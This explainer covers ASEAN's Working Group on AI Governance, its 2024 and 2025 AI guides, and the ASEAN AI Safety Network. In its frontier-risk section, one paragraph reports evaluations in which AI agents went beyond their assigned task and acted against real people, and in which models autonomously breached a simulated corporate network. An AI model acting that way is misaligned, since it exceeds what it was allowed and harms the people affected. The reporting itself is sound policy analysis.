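# The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)

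## What is the working group, who belongs to it and what may it do?

The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) is a committee of government officials from the member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They draft voluntary regional guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), organise training and joint studies, and act as ASEAN's contact point on AI for outside governments and companies. ASEAN's senior digital officials set up the group in March 2024. Its chair is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that regulates and promotes the country's telecoms, media and digital industries. The group's main product so far is a guide for policymakers on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code), which ASEAN launched in January 2025.

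### ASEAN and its digital officials

ASEAN had ten member states when the working group began: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Timor-Leste became the eleventh on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025).

Unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no parliament or commission that passes laws for its members. Under the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), it is an intergovernmental organisation whose members promise to respect one another's sovereignty and stay out of one another's internal affairs. They decide by consultation and consensus, so one determined government can hold up a decision. If an ASEAN commitment needs legal force inside a country, that country has to pass the law itself.

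ASEAN's *Major Sectoral Bodies/Committees* sets out the hierarchy for digital policy. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), a yearly meeting of the ministers in charge of digital technology, is at the top. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) is next. Its members are directors-general, who meet about three times a year, usually together with the heads of the national telecoms regulators. The working groups are below ADGSOM, and the older ones, on subjects such as cybersecurity and data governance, consist of director-level officials. WG-AI probably does too, though ASEAN's list does not yet include it. Working groups write drafts, which the senior officials review and the ministers endorse. Heads of government take up only the largest items, such as the October 2025 declaration that created the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE).

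### How the group began

The proposal for a working group came out of ASEAN's first guidance on AI. In February 2024 the digital ministers launched the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 guide), written for organisations that use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict. In a chapter for policymakers, ASEAN made three recommendations for the region:

- set up a working group on AI governance;
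- adapt the guide to generative AI;
- compile a compendium of use cases from organisations that put the guide into practice.

The first recommendation was partly meant to help carry out the other two. ASEAN wanted the group's members to roll out the guide's recommendations together, and it suggested generative AI as "a good initial project".

At their February meeting, the ministers welcomed "the recommendation to set up a new Working Group under ADGSOM", according to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024). IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* records that the group was founded some weeks later, at a retreat of the senior officials and telecoms regulators in Phnom Penh.

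Other texts give different dates. The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024) says the February meeting established the group, but that meeting only recommended it. In its press release on the retreat of 19–21 March, ASEAN (2024) reported the first meeting of a different working group, on online scams, and did not mention WG-AI. By 7 June, ASEAN's science ministers had noted "the establishment of a Working Group" on AI governance under ADGSOM, in ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024). ASEAN's business bulletin of July 2024 reported that an ADGSOM representative had told a conference on 4 June that ASEAN "is forming" the group, but later in the same bulletin the group is already working on expanding the 2024 guide. The digital ministers did not welcome the group's establishment until January 2025, in ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025).

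Most likely, senior officials agreed on the group in March 2024, it was formed over the following months, and the ministers, who meet once a year, had their first chance to recognise it in January 2025. The ASEAN Secretariat also uses the March 2024 date, which its head of digital economy gave in a talk two years later (Superamanian (2026), in *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries*).

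Accounts of who founded the group also differ in emphasis. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, wrote in *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) that Singapore "established and convened" it. In The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance*, a Cambodian official, Sam Sethserey, described an agreement among all ten countries. These accounts are compatible, because Singapore chaired the senior officials that year and pushed the project but needed the other nine countries to agree.

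### The mandate and its revision in January 2025

In its 2024 guide, ASEAN listed five possible tasks for the future group and said the list was not exhaustive. The group could develop regional tools for AI governance, support policies on AI skills, support policies on investment in AI start-ups, and give researchers a platform for exchanging ideas with ASEAN. It could also follow new technology and recommend changes to the region's frameworks. ASEAN also wanted the group to advise any government that wished to adopt parts of the guide, and to discuss AI governance with dialogue partners, which are outside states and bodies with formal cooperation ties to ASEAN.

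The group's remit expanded ten months after its founding. ASEAN (2025) reported that the digital ministers wanted ADGSOM to do more to coordinate ASEAN's cooperation on AI, especially initiatives that affect policies, laws, regulations and standards, and direct dealings with AI companies. Officials revised the group's terms of reference to match, and MDDI described its new task as "to oversee and coordinate all AI work in ASEAN". That work extended beyond the digital ministers, since the science ministers, who sit in a separate ASEAN body, had adopted their own statement on AI the previous June.

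The group has less authority over the rest of ASEAN than the word "oversee" suggests. The digital ministers "invited" other ASEAN bodies to collaborate with ADGSOM on AI, and could hardly have done more, because each ministerial body works to its own mandate under the Charter. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) also formally gives ADGSOM the lead role, with WG-AI in support. On the same day, however, the ministers put policy harmonisation and AI safety "under the lead of" the working group in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). In practice, the group probably does the work and ADGSOM is accountable for it.

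ASEAN does not appear to have published either version of the terms of reference, which would settle such questions. IMDA gives the fullest public description of the mandate, dividing the work into three functions.

The first is developing frameworks and assessments, which covers regional principles and standards, assessments for particular industries, and roadmaps for putting them into effect. The clearest example is the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI (the 2025 guide), which the group wrote for policymakers. According to MDDI, common safety benchmarks and a regional testing framework were next.

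Under knowledge exchange and research, members share information on AI talent, study how AI affects livelihoods and monitor new technology. For the 2025 guide, for example, the group gathered cases from several countries, including PhoGPT, a language model from the Vietnamese company VinAI, and ThaiLLM, from Thailand's Big Data Institute.

The third function, capacity building and engagement, consists of workshops, forums and expert meetings that help governments build their own expertise. In September 2025 it included a course for AI policy leaders, held with Google and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

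### Members, meetings and the chair

The 2024 guide planned for representatives from each member state, and the group seems to work that way. Each country's ministry responsible for digital affairs takes part in the ADGSOM process, which in Cambodia is the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (MPTC). The Phnom Penh Post reported in October 2024 that each government consulted its own stakeholders on the 2025 guide after the group had drafted it. Khov Makara, a Cambodian secretary of state, told a consultation workshop in Phnom Penh that the group had decided unanimously to hold the workshop, which fits ASEAN's general rule of consensus. Timor-Leste has presumably taken a seat since joining ASEAN. Officials from all eleven states attended the senior officials' retreat in April 2026, according to MPTC (2026).

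According to IMDA, the group held its fourth meeting in June 2025 and its fifth in September 2025, both in Singapore. That makes five meetings in the eighteen months after its founding, or roughly one every three or four months. The group has no public timetable, and a sister group on data governance meets as often as its yearly work requires.

IMDA's chairmanship of the working group is separate from the chairs of ADGMIN and of ASEAN as a whole, which both change every year. Singapore chaired ADGMIN in 2024, Thailand in 2025 and Viet Nam in 2026, when Viet Nam also chaired the senior officials. Brunei was vice-chair in 2026 and is due to host the ministers in January 2027. The state that chairs ASEAN hosts the leaders' summits. Malaysia held that chair in 2025, and Singapore will hold it in 2027.

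The chair of WG-AI does not follow either rotation. IMDA still held it in September 2025, eight months after Singapore had handed the ADGMIN chair to Thailand. Neither IMDA nor ASEAN seems to have announced a term of office or a successor, so it is unclear whether the post rotates.

MDDI wrote that Singapore's efforts in the group ensure that "our businesses' and citizens' interests are well-represented". If IMDA keeps the working group's chair, Singapore will chair both the group and ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said that the country will use the ASEAN chairmanship to align approaches to AI governance across the region, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows as Asean* (2026).

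### Money and outside partners

WG-AI has no known budget of its own. Each year, ASEAN member states propose digital projects, senior officials examine the proposals and budgets, and ministers endorse the final list. ASEAN (2026) reported that Cambodia put forward four digital projects for 2027 at the April 2026 retreat, and that officials reviewed full proposals and budgets for all members in Jakarta around the start of July. Ministers endorsed 17 projects for 2026.

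Some of the money comes from a common fund, the ASEAN Digital Fund, which ASEAN renamed from the ASEAN ICT Fund in January 2026. Before then, the fund supported a "Public-Private Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence" that collected recommendations from industry. Dialogue partners also contribute. In the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2025* of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan planned cooperation on AI policy and safety evaluation, and in the ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* it promised further payments into a joint technology fund. It is unclear how much of this reaches WG-AI's own projects.

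Dialogue partners take part through consultation. ASEAN's digital ministers and senior officials hold separate meetings with them alongside their own and agree an annual work plan with each partner. WG-AI is the focal point for the AI items in that cooperation, and IMDA names the United States, China and the European Union as key partners. The World Bank joined as a development partner in 2025, and its 2026 plan with ASEAN includes collaboration with the group. Partners can also deal directly with ministers. In May 2026 the United States hosted a first AI roundtable with ASEAN ministers in Singapore, where participants discussed how an American AI export programme could support members' policymaking, according to CAND's *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026).

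Companies have no seat either, but the 2024 guide provided for consulting industry "where appropriate", and the group has since scheduled events with Microsoft and Google around its meetings. This gives officials access to expertise that several of their governments lack. However, Google has helped to run a course for policymakers in a field where their decisions affect its business.

### What the group cannot do

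WG-AI cannot make law, inspect a company or penalise anyone. Its terms of reference, which may be unpublished, could hardly grant such powers, because the senior officials and ministers above it have none to delegate. When the ministers endorse a draft, it becomes an agreed ASEAN text but remains voluntary. ASEAN stated in the 2024 guide that the document "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". The Charter requires members to pass domestic legislation where needed to meet their obligations, but a voluntary guide creates no such obligation, so a government that ignores one breaks no ASEAN rule.

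The member states have to negotiate a treaty to make binding commitments. They have been negotiating one, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they aimed to sign in November 2026, according to The Star. AI has only a modest place in it. Superamanian lists AI under "cooperation on emerging topics", which aims to set up mechanisms for regulators to work together.

The group's influence therefore depends on whether governments find its advice useful. The digital ministers seem content with that. In ASEAN's January 2026 statement, they described the recommendations from the public-private dialogue as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks" and said each state could choose from them according to its priorities, institutions and level of technology.

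## What do the 2024 and 2025 guides say?

ASEAN intended its two guides to be used together. The 2024 guide is mainly for organisations that build (developers) or use (deployers) traditional AI systems. Its definitions and practices still apply unless the 2025 guide changes them.

### Principles and practice in the 2024 guide

ASEAN based the 2024 guide on seven principles:

- transparency and explainability: deployers tell people when AI plays a part in a decision and explain how it reached its result;
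- fairness and equity: they test for bias and correct it, so that the system does not deepen existing discrimination;
- security and safety: they protect the system against attack and make sure that humans can step in to prevent harm;
- human-centricity: the system benefits people and does not trick them into choices against their interests;
- privacy and data governance: developers and deployers collect only the data they need and follow data protection law;
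- accountability and integrity: identifiable people answer for the system's decisions and correct its errors;
- robustness and reliability: the system copes with unexpected input and gives consistent results.

ASEAN consulted earlier principles from UNESCO and the European Union, and little in its list is specific to Southeast Asia. In its advice on risk, though, ASEAN asks deployers to consider local norms and each country's digital maturity.

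The rest of the framework has four components that turn the principles into tasks. One is internal governance, in which an organisation decides who is responsible for its AI. A large company might set up an ethics board of lawyers, engineers and ethicists, while a small one can concentrate on its riskiest systems. ASEAN gives the example of the Singapore government, whose teams may experiment freely with language models but need a central group's approval before testing a product on outside users, and again before releasing it.

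Operations management covers a system's whole life, from defining the problem and collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, tests its models on a fixed dataset before release, then monitors them for falling accuracy. Under communication with stakeholders, deployers tell users that they are dealing with AI and give them a way to complain. If a fully automated decision could seriously affect someone, ASEAN considers it reasonable to let that person ask for a human review.

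### How a bank would decide on human involvement

The remaining component is a method for deciding how closely humans should control an AI system. ASEAN describes three levels. With a human in the loop, the AI makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the AI decides, but a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts without human override, as when a shopping site recommends products.

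ASEAN did not work through a lending case, but a bank could apply the method to mortgage applications as follows.

1. The bank defines its purpose, such as faster and more consistent decisions, and checks it against the seven principles.
2. It estimates how severe the harm from a mistake could be. A wrong refusal could cost a family a home, and a wrong approval could leave them with a debt they cannot repay. Reversibility also matters: the bank can overturn a refusal, but by then another buyer may have the house.
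3. It estimates how likely harm is. Even if the bank removes ethnicity from its data, something like a postcode may stand in for it, which ASEAN calls proxy bias. The bank would therefore compare results across groups of applicants.
4. It places the system on a grid, with severity on one axis and probability on the other. Mortgages are high on severity, and if the tests reveal bias they are high on probability too. For that combination, ASEAN recommends a human in the loop.
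5. It checks that human involvement is practical. In high-speed trading it is not, but a mortgage decision is slow enough for a loan officer to review.

The officer has to understand what drove the AI's recommendation. ASEAN warns of "automation bias", in which people get so used to a system being right that they approve its occasional mistakes. The bank should also explain refusals, and ASEAN offers sample wording: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

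A mistake does less harm when the loan is a small credit line in a phone app, so the same bank might instead let the AI decide while staff monitor refusal rates and review cases on request.

The method leaves much to the judgement of the organisation that uses it. ASEAN sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, but defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability. Read literally, that definition covers three of the grid's four squares and minimal risk covers the fourth, leaving none for medium risk. ASEAN also set no numerical thresholds, because the meaning of harm varies by sector. Two banks could therefore follow the same steps in good faith and give their loan officers very different roles.

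Organisations can record their reasoning in a risk assessment template, which ASEAN adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. It has 39 questions, 23 of them about operations. Some need only a yes or no, such as whether the purpose of the system is clear, while others require organisations to describe the possible harm. The template has no score or pass mark, and ASEAN does not ask anyone to submit it to a regulator. It is useful as a checklist and a record for auditors, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

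### How ASEAN produced the 2025 guide

Representatives of all ten countries then in ASEAN discussed the working group's draft at the workshop in Phnom Penh on 17 October 2024, according to The Phnom Penh Post. ASEAN launched the finished text on 17 January 2025.

ASEAN also says it reviewed the literature extensively. Its list of sources includes the EU's AI Act, a 2023 American executive order, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft. The list has nothing from a consumer or human rights group, though ASEAN says it is not exhaustive.

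The only outside experts ASEAN names are from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. Accenture's internal AI programme is also one of the guide's four use cases. The main economic estimate, that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion through 2038, is Accenture's too. It covers the wider Asia-Pacific region, so ASEAN's share is unclear. Accenture had a commercial interest in the subject, though none of this shows that it steered the recommendations.

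Singapore's influence is easier to trace. Singapore's IMDA, which chairs the working group, had already published a generative AI framework with its AI Verify Foundation. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore* (2025), judged the nine recommendations "generally similar" to those in that framework.

### Six risks of generative AI

The 2025 guide covers six risks that ASEAN had listed a year earlier. The first, "mistakes and anthropomorphism", is that generative AI can produce errors that sound fluent and human, such as wrong medical advice or computer code with security holes. The second, "factually inaccurate responses and disinformation", is similar but concerns the effect on the public when false information spreads widely and people stop trusting reliable sources.

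The third risk is deepfakes, impersonation and fraud. AI can also write phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. At the Phnom Penh workshop, the Cambodian official Khov Makara cited a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million to a deepfake scam.

The other three risks come largely from training data. Developers may infringe copyright if they train a model on protected works without a legal basis, or if its output is too close to an existing work. A model can memorise personal information and later reveal it, and employees may give away company secrets by typing them into a chatbot. Models also reproduce bias. The 2024 guide describes image generators that showed an "African worker" in ragged clothes and a "European worker" as wealthy.

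ASEAN wrote in 2025 that emerging norms and practices in industry and society were already dealing with many of these risks effectively. It cited no evidence for this, but the belief helps explain why its proposals rely so heavily on sharing good practice.

### Nine dimensions and fourteen proposals

ASEAN organised its response into nine "dimensions" of policy. Under them are fourteen "areas for ASEAN to explore".

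| Dimension | Areas for ASEAN to explore |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree on what shared responsibility means |
| Data | Share data for regional models; develop a common approach to personal data and data governance |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write guidelines for developers and deployers; agree on what developers should disclose |
| Incident reporting | Agree on how to define, track and report incidents |
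| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and testing tools |
| Security | Support the search for vulnerabilities; share security knowledge; write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Build the region's ability to identify AI-generated content |
| Safety and alignment research and development | Share research and identify regional priorities |
| AI for public good | Compile examples of responsible use; promote public education |

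The 2025 proposals are for ASEAN as a region. In the 2024 guide, ASEAN had also advised national governments to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote governance tools and raise public awareness. In 2025 it stated that recommendations to national policymakers "are not included in this exercise", though in the conclusion it invited member states to apply the regional recommendations voluntarily. A government that did so would have to work out for itself what a proposal such as "a common understanding around incident reporting" requires in its own country. ASEAN set no deadlines and did not assign the fourteen areas to particular bodies.

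#### Shared responsibility

Several companies are usually involved in a generative AI product. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the fault could lie with the developer of the underlying model, the firm that turned it into a chatbot or the hospital that deployed it. ASEAN suggests learning from cloud computing, where providers and customers divide their duties and set measurable standards of service.

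The 2025 guide proposes forums where developers, cloud companies, deployers, regulators and civil society would work out a similar division of responsibility for AI. They might produce a voluntary framework or a set of principles, in line with the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. ASEAN did not suggest a division of its own. In 2024 it had called for work on "responsibility and liability", but the accountability section of the 2025 guide does not discuss liability. A voluntary framework could list what a hospital should check before it buys a chatbot, but a patient's claim for compensation would still depend on national law.

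#### Incident reporting

ASEAN uses "AI incident" to mean a failure that causes sufficiently severe harm. Companies can report weaknesses before anything goes wrong. After an incident, staff usually report it internally first, and the company may then need to tell regulators, customers or users. ASEAN wants reporting duties to be proportionate, for instance by linking them to the incident's severity. It also notes that general rules on data breaches and cyberattacks already cover some AI failures.

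ASEAN proposed a common understanding of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents. It would borrow terms from cybersecurity and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has worked on a definition of an AI incident. This is modest but necessary groundwork, since regulators in two countries cannot easily compare reports about the same product if they count different things as incidents. ASEAN did not propose a regional database, a duty to report or an office to receive the reports.

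#### Regional testing benchmarks

ASEAN compares independent testing of AI to the auditing of company accounts. It warns that testers have no settled method for generative AI and that there may be too few of them. It proposes regional benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing systems) for safety, fairness and performance. These would reflect the region's languages, cultures and values, because a chatbot that behaves well in English may not do so in Khmer or Burmese. ASEAN would also agree on a list of preferred testing tools, so companies could be more confident that a test would be accepted across the region.

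Project Moonshot, already among the use cases, is one candidate for a regional standard. IMDA built the free toolkit with industry partners to test applications based on language models. It puts sets of questions to a model and scores the answers. It also automates red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and presents the results in a report for non-specialists. Basing the standard on Moonshot would save other members the cost of building their own tools, but it would also give Singapore considerable influence over what counts as safe.

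#### Safety and alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ASEAN acknowledges that experts do not yet understand many effects of generative AI and still disagree about how to guarantee its behaviour. ASEAN wants both technical and social research, including on effects on work and the environment.

Although the heading includes the words "research and development", ASEAN limits its own role to bringing researchers together to share findings and identify priorities for the region. Any AI safety institutes or similar bodies in member states would coordinate to avoid duplicating work and would connect ASEAN to international discussions. ASEAN did not propose a joint laboratory or a research fund. That suits an organisation with little money of its own, but it would leave members without researchers in the field dependent on those that have them.

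#### The other five dimensions

ASEAN suggests a catalogue of machine-readable data from across the region because Western language models perform worse in Southeast Asian languages. Two of the use cases describe models that countries were developing on their own. Viet Nam's PhoGPT was trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text, and the Thai government was investing about US$3 million in ThaiLLM. ASEAN also wants closer coordination on personal data, partly because developers often collect training data from the internet without a clear legal basis.

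For development and deployment, ASEAN proposes common safety guidelines and labels for AI models, similar to food labels, that would show deployers what they are buying without exposing trade secrets. The security proposals include support for bug bounties, which reward people for finding and reporting flaws. On content provenance, ASEAN favours watermarks and other technical markers that identify AI-generated material, but acknowledges that people can remove or alter some of them. The last dimension, AI for public good, covers helping governments use AI in public services and teaching citizens to recognise its risks.

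The Accenture case belongs to the dimension on development and deployment. The company assesses the risk of each AI use and has given basic training to its staff of about 750,000 and deeper ethics training to the 30,000 most involved. Each of the four cases shows that an organisation in the region has adopted a practice that ASEAN recommends, but none includes an outside evaluation of whether the practice reduced harm.

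### Frontier risks

The 2025 guide has one page on "frontier and systemic risks for future consideration". It describes three kinds of frontier risk. The first is misuse, since advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run larger and more convincing scams. The second is loss of control, in which AI becomes fully autonomous and independent of human constraint. The third is misalignment, which the guide places "in the longer term", when AI agents that improve themselves and work without oversight could pursue their goals in ways that harm people. The systemic risks include job losses, threats to privacy, and the energy and water that AI consumes.

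ASEAN reported that experts disagreed about whether and when loss of control could happen. It also reported "broad consensus" that "current technology does not have the capability to pose such risks". The executive summary described frontier and systemic risks from highly advanced models as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". "Not widespread" could describe the risks or the models, and Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, took it to mean the technology.

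By late 2026, official evaluators were reporting more serious capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help, in tests with their cyber safeguards switched off. Two months earlier, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discussed an incident in which AI agents under evaluation went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people.

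The network test is relevant to misuse, and the incident falls well short of the full autonomy ASEAN had in mind. Even so, ASEAN's reassurance about "current technology" describes the systems of January 2025 and is unreliable for those of late 2026. The fourteen proposals would do little to address this. Only the proposal on secure design mentions frontier risks directly, citing AI-written phishing and code, and none calls for testing models for dangerous capabilities. ASEAN called the 2024 guide a "living document" that it would review periodically, but neither guide has a date for its next revision.

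## What has the group done since January 2025, and how does it share the work with the ASEAN AI Safety Network?

WG-AI does not seem to have published another guide since January 2025. Its known work since then is mainly two meetings in Singapore, training and seminars with technology companies, and a testing programme with Japan. Over the same period, Malaysia promoted a second regional body, ASEAN AI SAFE, whose remit overlaps with the group's. ASEAN AI SAFE was probably not yet operating in early December 2026.

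### Meetings and projects

IMDA gives dates for two meetings after the launch of the 2025 guide:

- On 16–17 June 2025, the group held its fourth meeting alongside a Microsoft seminar on "The New AI Economy".
- On 10–12 September 2025, it held its fifth meeting alongside the executive course for policymakers that Google helped to run.

In January 2026 the digital ministers noted the group's progress and received a report on the Public-Private Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence. They did not name the dialogue's organiser, but WG-AI was probably involved, because ASEAN described the group as dealing with industry "through public–private dialogue".

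There is no public sign of a sixth meeting. At its earlier pace, the group would have met about four more times by December 2026. ASEAN's report on the senior officials' meetings in Jakarta, which ended on 2 July, mentions that a cybersecurity council and a radio spectrum group met on the sidelines, but does not mention WG-AI. This is only weak evidence that the group has become less active, because ASEAN rarely publicises meetings at this level and IMDA last updated its page about the group in September 2025.

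### Which of the 2025 guide's proposals have moved?

The group has made the most progress on testing, which MDDI had named as its next task. In January 2026, ASEAN and Japan promised in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) to "deepen ongoing collaboration" with WG-AI on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. Part of this work takes place under an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. The word "ongoing" suggests that the collaboration had already begun, but the group does not appear to have released a benchmark yet.

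Japan and the group also plan to map the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code, onto the 2025 guide. Such a mapping usually sets the two texts side by side, so that a company following one can see what else it would have to do to follow the other. It could be useful because the 2025 guide is for policymakers and has little detailed advice for developers, while the G7 code is written for them.

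The compendium of use cases that ASEAN first recommended in 2024 has made less progress. In January 2026, the ministers still listed "real-life application and use cases" among the things to explore. The four cases in the 2025 guide are the closest thing to a compendium so far.

ASEAN has not visibly followed up on incident reporting, and it has not published the common definition of an AI incident that the guide proposed. ASEAN has a regional computer emergency response team, and since May 2025 all member states have been connected to the team's platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. Governments could use the platform to report an attack on an AI system, but it would be less suitable for reporting a hospital chatbot that gave dangerous advice without having been hacked.

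The proposals on shared responsibility, disclosure by developers and content provenance have no obvious successors either. A separate working group promotes standard contract terms for sending personal data across borders, but the ministers did not link that work to training regional AI models.

This pattern may have arisen because Singapore already has testing tools and Japan is willing to help, so work on benchmarks can start before every government has settled its own policy. A common approach to incidents or responsibility, however, requires eleven governments to agree on matters that affect their regulators and courts.

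### What the ministers gave the group in Hanoi

In the Hanoi Digital Declaration of 16 January 2026, the digital ministers gave WG-AI the lead on policy harmonisation and AI safety, with ASEAN AI SAFE as one of the mechanisms supporting it. ASEAN also listed practical tasks, including sharing good practice on AI infrastructure and setting up sandboxes, which are trials that let companies test new products under regulators' supervision.

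The ministers also confirmed the group as ASEAN's contact point on AI. They endorsed the World Bank's 2026 work plan, under which the bank will work with both WG-AI and ASEAN AI SAFE. The plan followed the senior officials' first consultation with the bank, and much of it covers subjects other than AI, such as digital identity and satellite regulation.

These decisions strengthened the group's claim to lead, but the declaration has no deadline or budget for its AI work.

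### How ASEAN AI SAFE began

Malaysia made the network a priority of its 2025 ASEAN chairmanship. The digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). At the same meeting, they widened WG-AI's mandate to include coordinating AI work across ASEAN. The two bodies' responsibilities have therefore overlapped from the beginning.

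Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other member states. It worked through a policy centre that MyDIGITAL, an agency under the ministry, hosts in partnership with the World Economic Forum.

ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration creating the network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). It is voluntary and non-binding, like the group's guides. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's intended functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and helping to develop national and regional safeguards. The leaders' concerns included misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the wide differences in technical capacity between member states.

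The declaration also names civil society as a partner, which could open the network to groups that have had little visible part in WG-AI's work. IMDA lists two of WG-AI's partners under "Academia and Civil Society": the ASEAN Foundation, an ASEAN body, and UNESCO, a United Nations agency.

The leaders left the network's operating rules and long-term funding to the digital ministers, and asked Malaysia, as "lead proponent", to coordinate the next steps and write a formal proposal. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), a secretariat in Malaysia would run operations and a Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials would set the direction.

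Malaysia has offered to host the secretariat, which suggests that it would pay at least some of the costs. Japan has promised to cooperate on a partnership programme for the network, focused on training and other capacity building. But neither ASEAN nor Malaysia seems to have published a budget or said what the other members would contribute.

### Was the network operating by December 2026?

Probably not. The expected opening date slipped during 2026:

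- In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, looked forward to formal establishment "by early 2026".
- On 28 October 2025, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early the next year, as reported by Engku Ab Latif (2025), in *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*.
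- In March 2026, Superamanian of the ASEAN Secretariat said only that the network would be established in 2026.
- On 18 July 2026, Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, said that it "will be formally established within this year".

No opening appears to have been announced by early December. A small team may have started work in Kuala Lumpur without publicity, but Kao's July statement is strong evidence that the network did not formally exist as an organisation in the middle of the year.

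In January 2026, the digital ministers called the network "newly established", probably meaning that the leaders' declaration had created it politically. The same ministers also wrote of the commitment to "operationalise" it, which suggests it was not yet operating.

The reason for the delay is unclear. The Business Council had expected the ministers to consider Malaysia's detailed proposal in Hanoi. After the meeting, Gobind said that the ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The ministers' joint statement does not approve operating rules or a funding model. If those were still unsettled, that alone could explain the delay.

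### Who is supposed to do what?

On paper, WG-AI leads and ASEAN AI SAFE supports it. The network is also meant to support ADGSOM.

| | WG-AI | ASEAN AI SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Position in late 2026 | Existing working group | Created by declaration, probably not yet operating |
| Leading country | Singapore, as chair | Malaysia, as lead proponent and host |
| People | Government officials | Planned permanent secretariat |
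| Policy | Leads harmonisation and drafts regional guides | Provides expertise and helps guide policy |
| Safety | Leads regional efforts and works on testing with Japan | Coordinates research and helps develop safeguards |
| Training | Organises workshops and courses | Builds members' capacity |
| Outside partners | Acts as ASEAN's contact point | Expects to form its own partnerships |

The lower half of the table shows how much the two remits overlap. If a dialogue partner offered to train regulators to test chatbots in Burmese, WG-AI could accept because it is the contact point for partners and the lead on safety. ASEAN AI SAFE could also accept because its purpose is to build capacity in AI safety.

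The January statement with Japan gives the clearest division of work so far. It assigns benchmarks, testing methods and the mapping of the G7 code to WG-AI, while the partnership programme with ASEAN AI SAFE focuses on capacity building. WG-AI therefore has the more technical safety work, possibly because it already existed and the network had no staff.

There is still a good case for having both. WG-AI's members are officials who meet a few times a year, whereas a permanent secretariat could maintain a list of incidents or coordinate research between meetings. The Governing Council might also help prevent duplication. If its members are the same senior officials who supervise WG-AI, they could decide which body takes each project. ASEAN has not published rules for deciding this, and the ministers' phrase "alignment and complementarity" does not explain how to divide the work.

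### AI documents that came from elsewhere

ASEAN has produced or endorsed other texts on AI that are easy to mistake for the group's work. One is the Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, which the digital ministers endorsed in January 2025. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) requested and paid for the roadmap, and DAI, an American development contractor, produced it. It builds on research by the consultancy Access Partnership.

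ASEAN's roadmap has one set of actions for the region and another for individual governments, whereas the 2025 guide left out national recommendations. The roadmap groups governments by readiness as "emerging", "promising" or "advanced". An emerging country might write a national AI strategy and choose an agency to coordinate it. A promising one might open a regulatory sandbox, while an advanced one might revise its existing governance framework to deal with new developments. WG-AI appears in the roadmap as a forum for discussion between governments, companies and civil society.

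The second text is a planned leaders' declaration on AI for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs). The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, initiated the declaration and made it one of that year's economic priorities. Superamanian said its aims included helping small firms adopt AI standards and raising their productivity and revenue. The Philippines also proposed a regional "AI MSME Hub", which leaders welcomed in May, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026).

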